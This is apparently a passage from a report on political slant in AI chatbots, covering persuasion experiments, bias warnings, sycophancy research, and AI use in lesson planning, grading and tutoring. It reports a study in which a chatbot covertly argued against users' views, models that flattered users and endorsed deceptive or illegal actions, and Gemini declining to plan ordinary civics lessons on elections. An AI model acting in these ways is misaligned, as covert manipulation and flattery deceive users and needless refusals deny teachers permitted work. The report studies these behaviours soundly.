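In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, average trust in the chatbot had risen slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

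For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups finished with a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of hints | One open conversation |
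|---|---|---|
| Average shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a basic income of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical length of the text about basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The hints had so little effect partly because people rarely saw them. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings, 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention of basic income. But even among people who received the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

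The tenfold difference between the two methods probably exaggerates the advantage of open persuasion. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some of the hints were weeks old when their effect was measured. In the British experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations, roughly four times the effect of the hints.

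A company that tried this would also risk annoying its customers. People who received the hints were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

### What this means for ordinary answers

The hints were deliberate and came up in conversations about something else. A left-leaning answer about the death penalty is different, because the user asked about the subject and the chatbot has no instruction to change anyone's mind. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. The slant was still deliberate, but the result suggests that a one-sided answer to a direct question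 can have a modest effect that lasts at least three weeks.

The neutral chatbot in the Washington study moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left on subjects that liberals usually support. This may be an effect of ordinary slant, or it may happen when people learn about something like the Lacey Act, a law against wildlife trafficking, from any source. The experiment had no group that read about the subjects elsewhere, so it can't separate the two explanations.

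In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 44 per cent of people who discussed American political issues with a chatbot said that it had changed their views. The researchers tested six models and found no significant overall difference between their effects on any of 12 topics. This makes it less likely that switching between those chatbots would change a person's politics much. The comparison can't rule out the effect of a slant that all six share, and most tests of political lean give reason to expect one.

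The effect of slanted answers on an election depends on which experiment better resembles real use. If the 8 per cent of adults who ask chatbots about an election all vote, and their chatbots all push them in the same direction, a shift of one vote per 100 of them, as with the hints, would change the overall result by roughly 0.08 percentage points. A shift of 21 votes per 100, as with the open conversation, would change it by roughly 1.7 points, enough to decide a close race. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it, so both figures are probably too high for a choice between well-known candidates.

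### Warning people about bias

Calling a chatbot biased can change how persuasive it is. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, published in February 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, then tried to talk them out of that belief.

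Some people first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The strongest version added a photograph of Sam Altman with Donald Trump for Democrats, or with Nancy Pelosi for Republicans, and cut persuasion by 28 per cent. Of the people who saw this version, 22 per cent completely abandoned their original belief, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw no warning. They also wrote more and argued more. A general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts made no difference.

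In this experiment, the warning made people less likely to accept the expert view. Complaints about "woke" AI could likewise lead people to discount a chatbot's accurate answers. The warning affected Democrats as well as Republicans, so Democrats who hear that a chatbot favours Trump may discount accurate answers too.

Other researchers had more success with a general warning. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that someone can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48 per cent without significantly lowering their trust in AI overall. The benefit was smaller when the researchers averaged points instead of percentages, at about 2 points on a 100-point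 scale, compared with a typical shift of about 8 points without a warning.

The two general warnings may have had different effects because of what they told people. DiGiuseppe and Robison described an imperfection that companies were trying to fix, while Orchinik and Rand warned that the chatbot might have a motive. People may ignore the possibility of error but become more careful when they suspect that someone is trying to influence them. This would also explain why a disclaimer like ChatGPT's "can make mistakes" failed to protect people in the 2026 autocomplete study. But the subjects also differed, since one experiment concerned economic beliefs on which most experts agree, while the other mostly concerned political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides.

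All of these warnings came before deliberate persuasion or deliberately biased text. No one knows how well they work against the mild slant of everyday answers, where they can help less because there is less influence to remove.

### Flattery and certainty

A chatbot can also affect people's politics by making them surer of what they already think. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examined flattery by eleven leading models. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects of this flattery.

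An earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describes one of these experiments, in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. Those who were flattered rated themselves about a point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Even so, they trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers more highly.

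Unlike most of the persuasion experiments, this one tested a realistic level of the behaviour, because the flattering chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. But it dealt with personal quarrels, not politics. Models adapt their political answers when a user names a party, so a conservative who mentions his politics may become more certain of his views rather than more liberal. If that happens widely, chatbots could drive voters further apart, even though most chatbots lean left when they know nothing about the user. Researchers could test this by running the same experiment with political opinions.

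### Months, years and younger users

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the conversation, and the follow-ups had mixed results on how long the effects last. In the British experiments, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that a single conversation changed people's attitudes only temporarily.

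The effects of repeated exposure to slanted answers might add up. The eight-week experiment found no clear sign of this in its weekly surveys, but its participants saw very few arguments, all on the same subject. Someone who asks ChatGPT about politics every week for five years might respond differently. That would be hard to study, because people who ask such questions differ from those who don't, and researchers can't easily keep a randomly chosen group away from chatbots for years.

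There is even less evidence about minors. The Washington study, the British experiments, the eight-week experiment and the flattery study all recruited adults. *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students* (Sparks, 2026) quotes Cinoo Lee, one of the flattery study's researchers, as saying that the implications could be "even more critical for kids and teenagers". That worry is reasonable, but the study did not test it. Teenagers may be easier to persuade because many of their political opinions are still forming. They are also less free to avoid politics. Adults rarely raise it with a chatbot, which limits the chatbot's influence on them, but a teacher can assign a whole class an essay on immigration.

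## Bias in lesson plans, explanations and grading

### How schools use chatbots

About six in ten American teachers use AI for their work, and three in ten use it at least weekly, according to Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*. The Gallup survey they describe covered 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026. Only 18 per cent had received any formal guidance from administrators, and 58 per cent had received no guidance of any kind on grading and feedback. A majority of British teachers used AI every week by autumn 2025, according to Wespieser's *From novelty to normal*. They used it mostly to plan lessons (54 per cent) and write quizzes (50 per cent), and rarely during lessons (11 per cent).

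*Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, a Stanford University study by Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues, examined more than 150,000 prompts that some 4,400 teachers sent to SchoolAI, a platform for schools, in October 2024. Just over half the prompts asked for a piece of work, such as a lesson plan, a quiz or comments on an essay. About two in five concerned the content of lessons. The largest category was requests for information about that content, such as what a cotton broker did, so many teachers were using the chatbot as a reference book. Most conversations contained fewer than ten prompts, which leaves little room for challenging a one-sided answer. The data are two years old, and SchoolAI has since changed its product.

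The share of American middle school, high school and college students who use chatbots for homework rose from 48 to 62 per cent between May and December 2025, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. Nearly half had used a chatbot to research a topic for school, and one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

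Two of the country's largest school systems have restricted students' use of generative AI. On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year ban for students up to eighth grade, nearly 600,000 children, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 high school students may use selected tools under a teacher's supervision. Later that day, Los Angeles barred its estimated 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for the school year, as Tech Policy Press' *America's two largest school districts impose AI moratoriums* reports. Until then, Los Angeles students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after a course in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. Candidates for Chicago's school board are signing a pledge to seek a three-year ban, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to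 the classroom* (2026).

*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) traces both decisions to parents' worries about technology in schools. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argued that children need human teachers and should work through hard problems themselves. Political bias had little to do with either decision. The bans will be hard to enforce. Google now puts an AI summary above its search results, and Los Angeles can only tell students not to interact with it. Neither ban applies to students' own phones at home.

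Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* contrasts students' and teachers' access to AI. New York's teachers may still plan lessons with it, so a 12-year-old who is barred from asking ChatGPT about immigration may get its account of the subject on a worksheet, with the teacher's authority behind it and no sign of where it came from.

### Which questions to teach as open

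Whether that worksheet is biased depends partly on what it should have contained. Educators were arguing about this long before chatbots. They usually describe a choice between teaching a question as settled, with an answer students should come to accept, and teaching it as open, with several answers students should weigh for themselves.

The British philosopher Michael Hand defends the epistemic criterion, which he took from an earlier philosopher, Robert Dearden. Under this criterion, a question is open only if people can hold opposing views on it without being unreasonable. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because people often disagree for bad reasons. Hand applies the test to moral questions as well as factual ones. In a 2008 article, he argued that schools should teach that homosexuality is not morally wrong, because the arguments that it is wrong fail.

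In *The Political Classroom* (2015), the American researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy give more weight to what a society is arguing about. They agree that evidence should settle factual questions. On policy questions, they also consider whether an issue is being disputed in politics, for example on ballots, in courts or in party platforms. Issues can move between open and settled over time. Whether women should vote was an open question in American schools in 1910 and is settled now.

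The two approaches agree on most topics. Both treat the human cause of global warming as settled and the death penalty as open. They differ on moral questions where one side has many supporters but arguments that the teacher considers poor. Hand's test then relies heavily on the teacher's judgment, and she may mistake her own politics for sound reasoning. Under a test based on live controversy, a well-funded campaign can keep a question open for years with a bad argument. I still expect most conservatives to prefer this test, because it doesn't let a profession that they think leans left decide which of their views are reasonable.

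English law requires some such balance in schools. The Education Act 1996 forbids state-maintained schools to promote partisan political views in any subject, and requires them to take reasonable steps to give pupils "a balanced presentation of opposing views" on political issues. In 2007 a school governor challenged in court a government plan to send Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* to schools. The judge took "balanced" to mean fair and dispassionate. He found the film broadly accurate but partisan, with nine departures from mainstream science, and allowed schools to show it if teachers had guidance notes that corrected these points. Under government guidance from 2022, the scientific facts of climate change are not a political issue, and schools needn't present misinformation for the sake of balance.

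The duty falls on the school, so a teacher who hands out a one-sided worksheet can't blame ChatGPT. Gore's film was a single, fixed work that a judge could watch, but a chatbot writes a new text for every teacher. Each time, it has to treat the question as settled or open, whether or not the teacher has thought about which it is.

### Lesson plans

*Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) examined AI-generated lesson plans for eighth-grade civics in Massachusetts. The researchers first asked ten local history teachers how they would word a request for a plan, and most suggested something short and general. In August 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for two plans on each of the state's 53 standards, one ordinary and one "highly interactive". The chatbots produced 310 plans containing 2,230 activities,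 but Gemini produced nothing for seven of the standards, including those on elections and political protest.

Two of the researchers coded every activity on two scales, and the other two checked the results. One scale, Bloom's taxonomy, ranks the kind of thinking a task requires. Only 10 per cent of the activities had students analyse, evaluate or create anything, while 45 per cent had them remember facts or listen to a presentation. Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference.

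The other scale comes from James Banks, a scholar of multicultural education, and has four levels:

- Contributions: the lesson mentions notable people or holidays from a minority's history.
- Additive: it includes such material without changing the main story.
- Transformation: students see events from the perspective of the groups involved.
- Social action: students act on a social problem themselves.

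The coders found no multicultural content in 94 per cent of the activities. Of the rest, nearly all were additive, one reached the level of transformation and none reached social action. A ChatGPT plan on political courage discussed the civil rights records of Abraham Lincoln and John F. Kennedy without naming any black civil rights leaders, although another suggested a short profile of Rosa Parks. A plan on equal protection for race, gender and disability left out the Americans with Disabilities Act.

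Trust and colleagues thought ChatGPT's output included too little about the people equity is meant to help, whereas the conservative complaint from Zubatov and Hochman was that it included too much about equity. Both criticisms can be right, because a chatbot may give a left-leaning answer to a direct question about affirmative action and still produce a bland, old-fashioned lesson on the branches of government.

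The 94 per cent figure sounds worse than it is. The researchers counted activities, including warm-up questions and slide shows, across all 53 standards, and some of those standards cover topics such as how Massachusetts organises its local government. A good lesson on that topic might have no multicultural content either. The omissions in lessons about civil rights are much harder to excuse.

The top of Banks' scale also depends on a contested view of what civics is for. A lesson in which students campaign against a social injustice would get the highest rating, but many conservative parents would call it activism, and an English school would have to consider whether the lesson promoted a partisan view. The scale measures how closely a plan follows one theory of good civics teaching, not whether the plan leans left or right.

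The study also doesn't show that chatbots plan worse lessons than people do, because it has no human plans for comparison. Trust and colleagues cite earlier research that found similar gaps in the lessons teachers sell one another online. In *Bots and Beginners* (Kessner and Kaka, 2025), ten experienced teacher educators rated AI-generated social studies plans above those written by trainee teachers. The panel was small and trainees set a low standard, but the comparison is relevant because trainees who are short of time are likely to use ChatGPT.

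In *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking*, Trust and Maloy suggest a more detailed prompt that asks for "hidden histories and untold stories" and for activities at the social action level. A teacher with other priorities could as easily ask for the founders' own arguments, or for the best case on each side. Short, general prompts are therefore the greater concern, because they leave the choice to the model.

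### Explanations without a second source

Suppose a 16-year-old asks a chatbot what caused the 2008 financial crisis. The commission Congress set up to answer this question split along party lines in 2011. Its six Democratic appointees stressed weak regulation and reckless risk-taking by banks. Three of the four Republicans put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble, and the fourth blamed government policies that encouraged risky mortgages.

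Like the invented answer about the minimum wage, a reply could be accurate and still lean towards the majority's account. It might open by explaining that deregulation had let banks take enormous risks, which would focus the rest of the answer on banks. It might leave out federal housing policy. Its one vivid example might be a trader collecting a bonus rather than a lender meeting a government target for loans to poorer families. Unlike an economist, the student would have no reason to notice what was missing.

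The slant can then grow. The student asks how the government could have prevented the crisis, and the chatbot recommends stricter rules for banks because it is building on its earlier answer. She bases her essay on that recommendation. Her teacher sees a clear, accurate essay that gives only one side of the argument, as many essays by 16-year-olds do.

A slanted textbook does similar damage, but far more people can catch the slant. Teachers read the book, parents can read it too, a school board may have approved it, and a class can argue about the same page. Usually only one person reads a chatbot's answer. A classmate who asks the same question may get a different answer, particularly if ChatGPT remembers things about each student.

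How often this happens, and how much it changes what students believe, is unknown, since the persuasion experiments used adults. Students' and teachers' statements about trust are only indirect evidence. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, about a third of teenagers thought AI would be better at teaching a skill than people who do it for a living, and about a quarter thought it would be worse. Teenagers who expected AI to harm society most often mentioned overreliance and the loss of critical thinking or creativity, while about one in ten mentioned misinformation or difficulty telling what is real.

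Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) warn in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 studies, that students increasingly accept what chatbots write without questioning it. They cite one earlier work for this and give no figure, so it is unclear how widespread the habit is. Trust and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which planning lessons with AI made trainee English teachers more confident, though they worried about its errors. Teachers can look up an error, but none of this research tested whether people would notice that an accurate answer had left out half the argument.

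### Marks

Conservative students have long suspected that left-leaning teachers mark them down, and an AI grader that leans left could do the same on a much larger scale. Most research on AI grading concerns race and language rather than politics, but it shows how an automatic grader can be unfair without anyone intending it.

In 2024 Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o mark 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. Expert raters had already marked them from 1 to 6. According to The Hechinger Report, neither the raters nor the model knew the students' race. The average marks were:

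| | Human raters | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Asian American students | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

GPT-4o scored white, black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the human raters did, and the gap for Asian Americans was roughly a fifth of a point larger. Johnson and Zhang couldn't explain the larger gap. One possible reason is that GPT-4o awarded only three 6s, the top mark, while the human raters awarded 732. This would lower scores most for the group that wrote the best essays, which in this collection was Asian Americans. The disparity nearly disappears in proportional terms, since GPT-4o's average was 76 per cent of the human average for all students and 74 per cent for Asian Americans.

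GPT-4o marked those essays without seeing any examples. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025), it marked about 5,200 similar essays after being given a sample essay for each mark and told how common each mark was. Its averages for different groups were then close to the human ones, but it still gave too many 3s and 4s and no 6s. Marks also bunched in the middle in a British study of 50 undergraduate bioscience essays. ChatGPT usually marked higher than the human markers, but it raised the marks of weak essays and lowered those of strong ones, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans*. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center calls using language models to mark essays "educational malpractice", on the grounds that a language model can't tell a piercing insight from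 a cliché. These results fit that claim well but don't prove it.

Research from 2026 suggests that models also mark the way a student writes when they have been told to ignore it. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways that were meant to leave the content alone. Two open models marked all the versions from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, informal language or non-standard English. The essays lost this much on average:

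| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 points | 1.20 points |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 points | 0.90 points |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 points | 0.30 points |

In mathematics and programming the penalties were small, and most could have been due to chance. Slang doesn't change whether a value of *x* is correct, but the quality of an essay's argument is hard to separate from its wording. Rewriting an essay in slang can also make its argument less precise, which is a weakness of the experiment. The researchers had one human mark for each question and none for the rewritten versions, so the study doesn't show whether teachers would have been any better at ignoring style. It also included only 20 essays. Even so, nearly two points out of ten is a large loss for a change that the grader was told to ignore.

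*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) used more than 25,000 real essays. GPT-4o could often identify from an essay whether English was the writer's first language, and its marks for non-native writers were less accurate when it identified them correctly. Recognising them may have changed how it marked their essays. But the writers who are easiest to recognise probably also make the most mistakes in English, which may make their essays harder to mark.

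### Comments and tutoring

A model's comments on a student's work can also vary with how the student is described. For *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), Stanford researchers submitted about 600 middle school essays to an AI model 13 times each, changing only the description of the student. According to Legal Insurrection's *Stanford Study Finds AI Grading Systems Give More Praise*, black and female students got more praise, while white students got more criticism and more comments on content. Despite that headline, the study examined written feedback, not grading. Mei Tan, the study's lead author, told The Hechinger Report that the models were picking up human biases. Teachers sometimes soften their criticism of students from certain backgrounds to avoid seeming unfair or discouraging.

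Legal Insurrection, a conservative blog, asked whether the result simply reflected what people had put into the systems. A reader could see the result as favouritism towards black and female students, or equally as a disservice to them, since a comment on a weak paragraph teaches a student more than a compliment does. Either way, two students who hand in the same essay should get the same help. A teacher would rarely tell ChatGPT a student's race, but a product that stores student profiles might supply it automatically.

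*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested for similar differences in tutoring. Five models taught mathematics, physics and chemistry to a student simulated by another model. The researchers changed how they described the student to the tutor, for example as an immigrant or as born in the country, but kept the student and the question the same. A separate model judged whether the tutor had spotted mistakes, broken the problem into steps, avoided giving away the answer, offered a usable next step and corrected errors in a suitable tone.

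For each comparison, the researchers calculated a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means that neither group got consistently better teaching. They then averaged these numbers over the five behaviours, ignoring the signs. The largest gaps were mostly in physics. Telling the tutor the student's first language produced gaps of up to 0.28 for a DeepSeek model and 0.21 for GPT-5 mini. Telling the DeepSeek model whether the student was an immigrant produced a gap of 0.22. Gender and family income mattered less. Extra training in how to teach moved the gaps from one behaviour to another without removing them.

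Because these averages ignore the sign of each difference, they don't show which group got the better teaching. They would also stay above zero for a perfectly fair tutor, since chance differences no longer cancel out. GPT-5 mini answered 150 physics questions for each group. With that many pairs, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.08, or more if many pairs were tied. The researchers treat 0.10 or more as meaningful, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise, but the three largest are well above that threshold. Real students would also behave differently from a simulated one, and the study didn't test lessons about politics.

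### Does a conservative essay get a lower mark?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether chatbots mark essays down for their political views. There is some reason to suspect that they do, because the reward models that Fulay and colleagues examined mostly gave left-leaning statements higher scores, and scoring a statement is similar to marking an essay. This lean varied by topic, so any bias in marking might too.

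*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), which concerns questions without a consensus answer, has the closest design to a test of bias in grading. One copy of a model writes up to 100 words in support of each side, and another copy scores each text from 0 to 10 or picks the better of the two. A school would instead need to know how a model applies a marking guide to students' essays.

The test wouldn't be hard to run. Here is an invented example:

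1. Writers produce 200 pairs of essays on open questions such as the death penalty. The two essays in a pair take opposite sides but match in length, structure, use of evidence and quality of English.
2. Experienced teachers from both parties mark the essays without knowing the purpose of the test. The researchers keep only pairs that both groups of teachers rate as equal, and replace the rest.
3. The chatbot marks each essay from 1 to 6 in a new conversation, using the same marking guide.
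4. For each pair, the researchers subtract the conservative essay's mark from the progressive essay's mark.

Suppose the average gap across 200 pairs is 0.2 points in favour of the progressive essays, with a standard deviation (how much the gap varies from pair to pair) of 0.9. The standard error of the average is 0.9 ÷ √200, or about 0.064. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, from about 0.08 to 0.32. This interval excludes zero, so chance would be a poor explanation for the gap. With only 50 pairs, the interval would run from −0.05 to 0.45, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the grader was fair.

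A gap of 0.2 points is about the size of the extra penalty for Asian Americans in the ETS study. If the chatbot gives only whole marks, that amounts to one extra point lost in every five essays. An individual student would not notice it, because with this much variation, even a fair grader would give scores that differ by 0.9 points or more in about a third of pairs. A student who asks ChatGPT to mark his essay and then a version that argues the opposite therefore learns very little about whether it is biased.

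The interval accounts only for chance. If the progressive essays really were slightly better, the result would look the same, which is why the teachers' marks in the second step matter so much. Two hundred pairs on ten topics also provide less information than two hundred independent pairs would, because a chatbot that marks down one argument against gun control will probably mark down the next. The calculation should therefore allow for similarities between pairs on the same topic. The essays also need to address open questions. An essay that denies global warming should lose marks for factual errors, so including it would make a good grader look biased.

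I would add one more condition, in which the chatbot has been told that the teacher is a conservative or a progressive. Models change their answers a great deal when the user names a political party. If their grading changes too, a student's grade could depend on the teacher's personal conversations with the chatbot.

Human graders may also be politically biased, but the evidence for this is weaker than many students assume. In a 2015 experiment with undergraduate essays, the political scientists Paul Musgrave and Mark Rom found little sign that graders' or students' politics affected the marks. A school that replaced such graders with a chatbot might introduce a bias it didn't have before.

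### What conservatives and progressives fear

Many American conservatives think that schools already teach progressive views on race and gender as settled. Since 2021 several Republican-led states have restricted how teachers discuss these subjects, and in January 2025 President Trump signed an order against "radical indoctrination" in schools. To people with this worry, ChatGPT is another way for these views to reach the classroom, and one that parents can't inspect. The College Fix's *ChatGPT tech promotes left wing bias* reported Motoki and colleagues' warning that the chatbot's lean has implications for universities and elections. Tests of ChatGPT's ordinary answers give this concern a solid basis, but nobody seems to have measured whether the lean carries over into lesson plans or grades.

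Progressives worry more about who gets left out and who gets marked down. The civics study supports the concern about omission. The work on writing style and the older finding of prejudice against African American English support the concern about grading. These tests are more direct than anything conservatives can point to in schools, though most used models that are now out of date. Many progressives also object to the companies themselves. Mamdani complained that the tech industry wants people to believe AI in early education is inevitable.

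No default lesson plan will satisfy both groups. Many conservatives would see a plan that followed Trust and Maloy's advice as political activism, while a plan that treated civil rights as a list of amendments and court cases would score very low on Banks' scale. Refusing to write a plan doesn't solve the problem either. Gemini avoided any charge of bias when it declined to plan lessons on elections, but it was useless for teaching civics.

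Legislatures and elected school boards settle such disputes by deciding what children study, and voters can replace them. A teacher who uses a chatbot's lesson plan unchanged lets a company in California make part of that decision, and usually doesn't notice.

### Safeguards

The easiest precaution in grading is to start a new conversation for every essay. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) tested models on reports from advanced software engineering courses and found that earlier exchanges affected how reliably the models marked the next report. In the Stanford data, though, the typical conversation with SchoolAI's essay-grading assistant contained ten messages from the teacher, and Leiva and colleagues think this is because teachers paste in one student's work after another.

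Teachers can also mark a few essays themselves and use them to correct the model's marks on the rest, as *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) recommends. If the model's marks for those essays are 0.9 points too low on average, the teacher adds 0.9 to everybody's. This corrects for harsh grading of the whole class, but not for unequal treatment within it. In the ETS study, adding 0.9 to every mark would have corrected the overall average but left Asian Americans about 0.2 points short. To find a gap like that, a school has to compare groups of students, using far more essays than one class produces.

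Removing names and descriptions of students should reduce bias in feedback, since the descriptions changed the comments in the Stanford experiment. This is only a partial remedy, because a model can often infer a student's background from the writing.

Telling the model to be fair has a better record against political slant than against bias over writing style. In Jadhav and colleagues' tests, large penalties remained even though the prompt said to ignore style. They didn't run a version without that instruction, so it may have reduced the penalties. Readers in Westwood's experiments saw less slant when the prompt asked for neutrality. Those readers were adults judging short answers, but a teacher loses nothing by asking for the best case on each side of an open question. She still has to decide which questions are open and say so in the prompt.

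When students ask a chatbot their own questions, they can check its answers against a second source, preferably one that disagrees with it. A second chatbot is a weaker check because most chatbots lean the same way. In a lesson on the 2008 crisis, a teacher could give the class the commission's majority report and its dissents, then have students mark what the chatbot left out. This exercise requires no special software and teaches students to look for omissions, which fact-checking does not teach.

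New York City plans to give every high school student two 45-minute lessons a year on AI, including its biases. Warnings have reduced persuasion in some experiments on adults, but it is unknown whether lessons like these help teenagers spot a slanted answer. The city could test this cheaply by giving the lessons to a randomly chosen half of its high schools in the autumn and to the rest in the spring. Between the two rounds, it could show all the students the same one-sided answer and compare how many in each group noticed what was missing.
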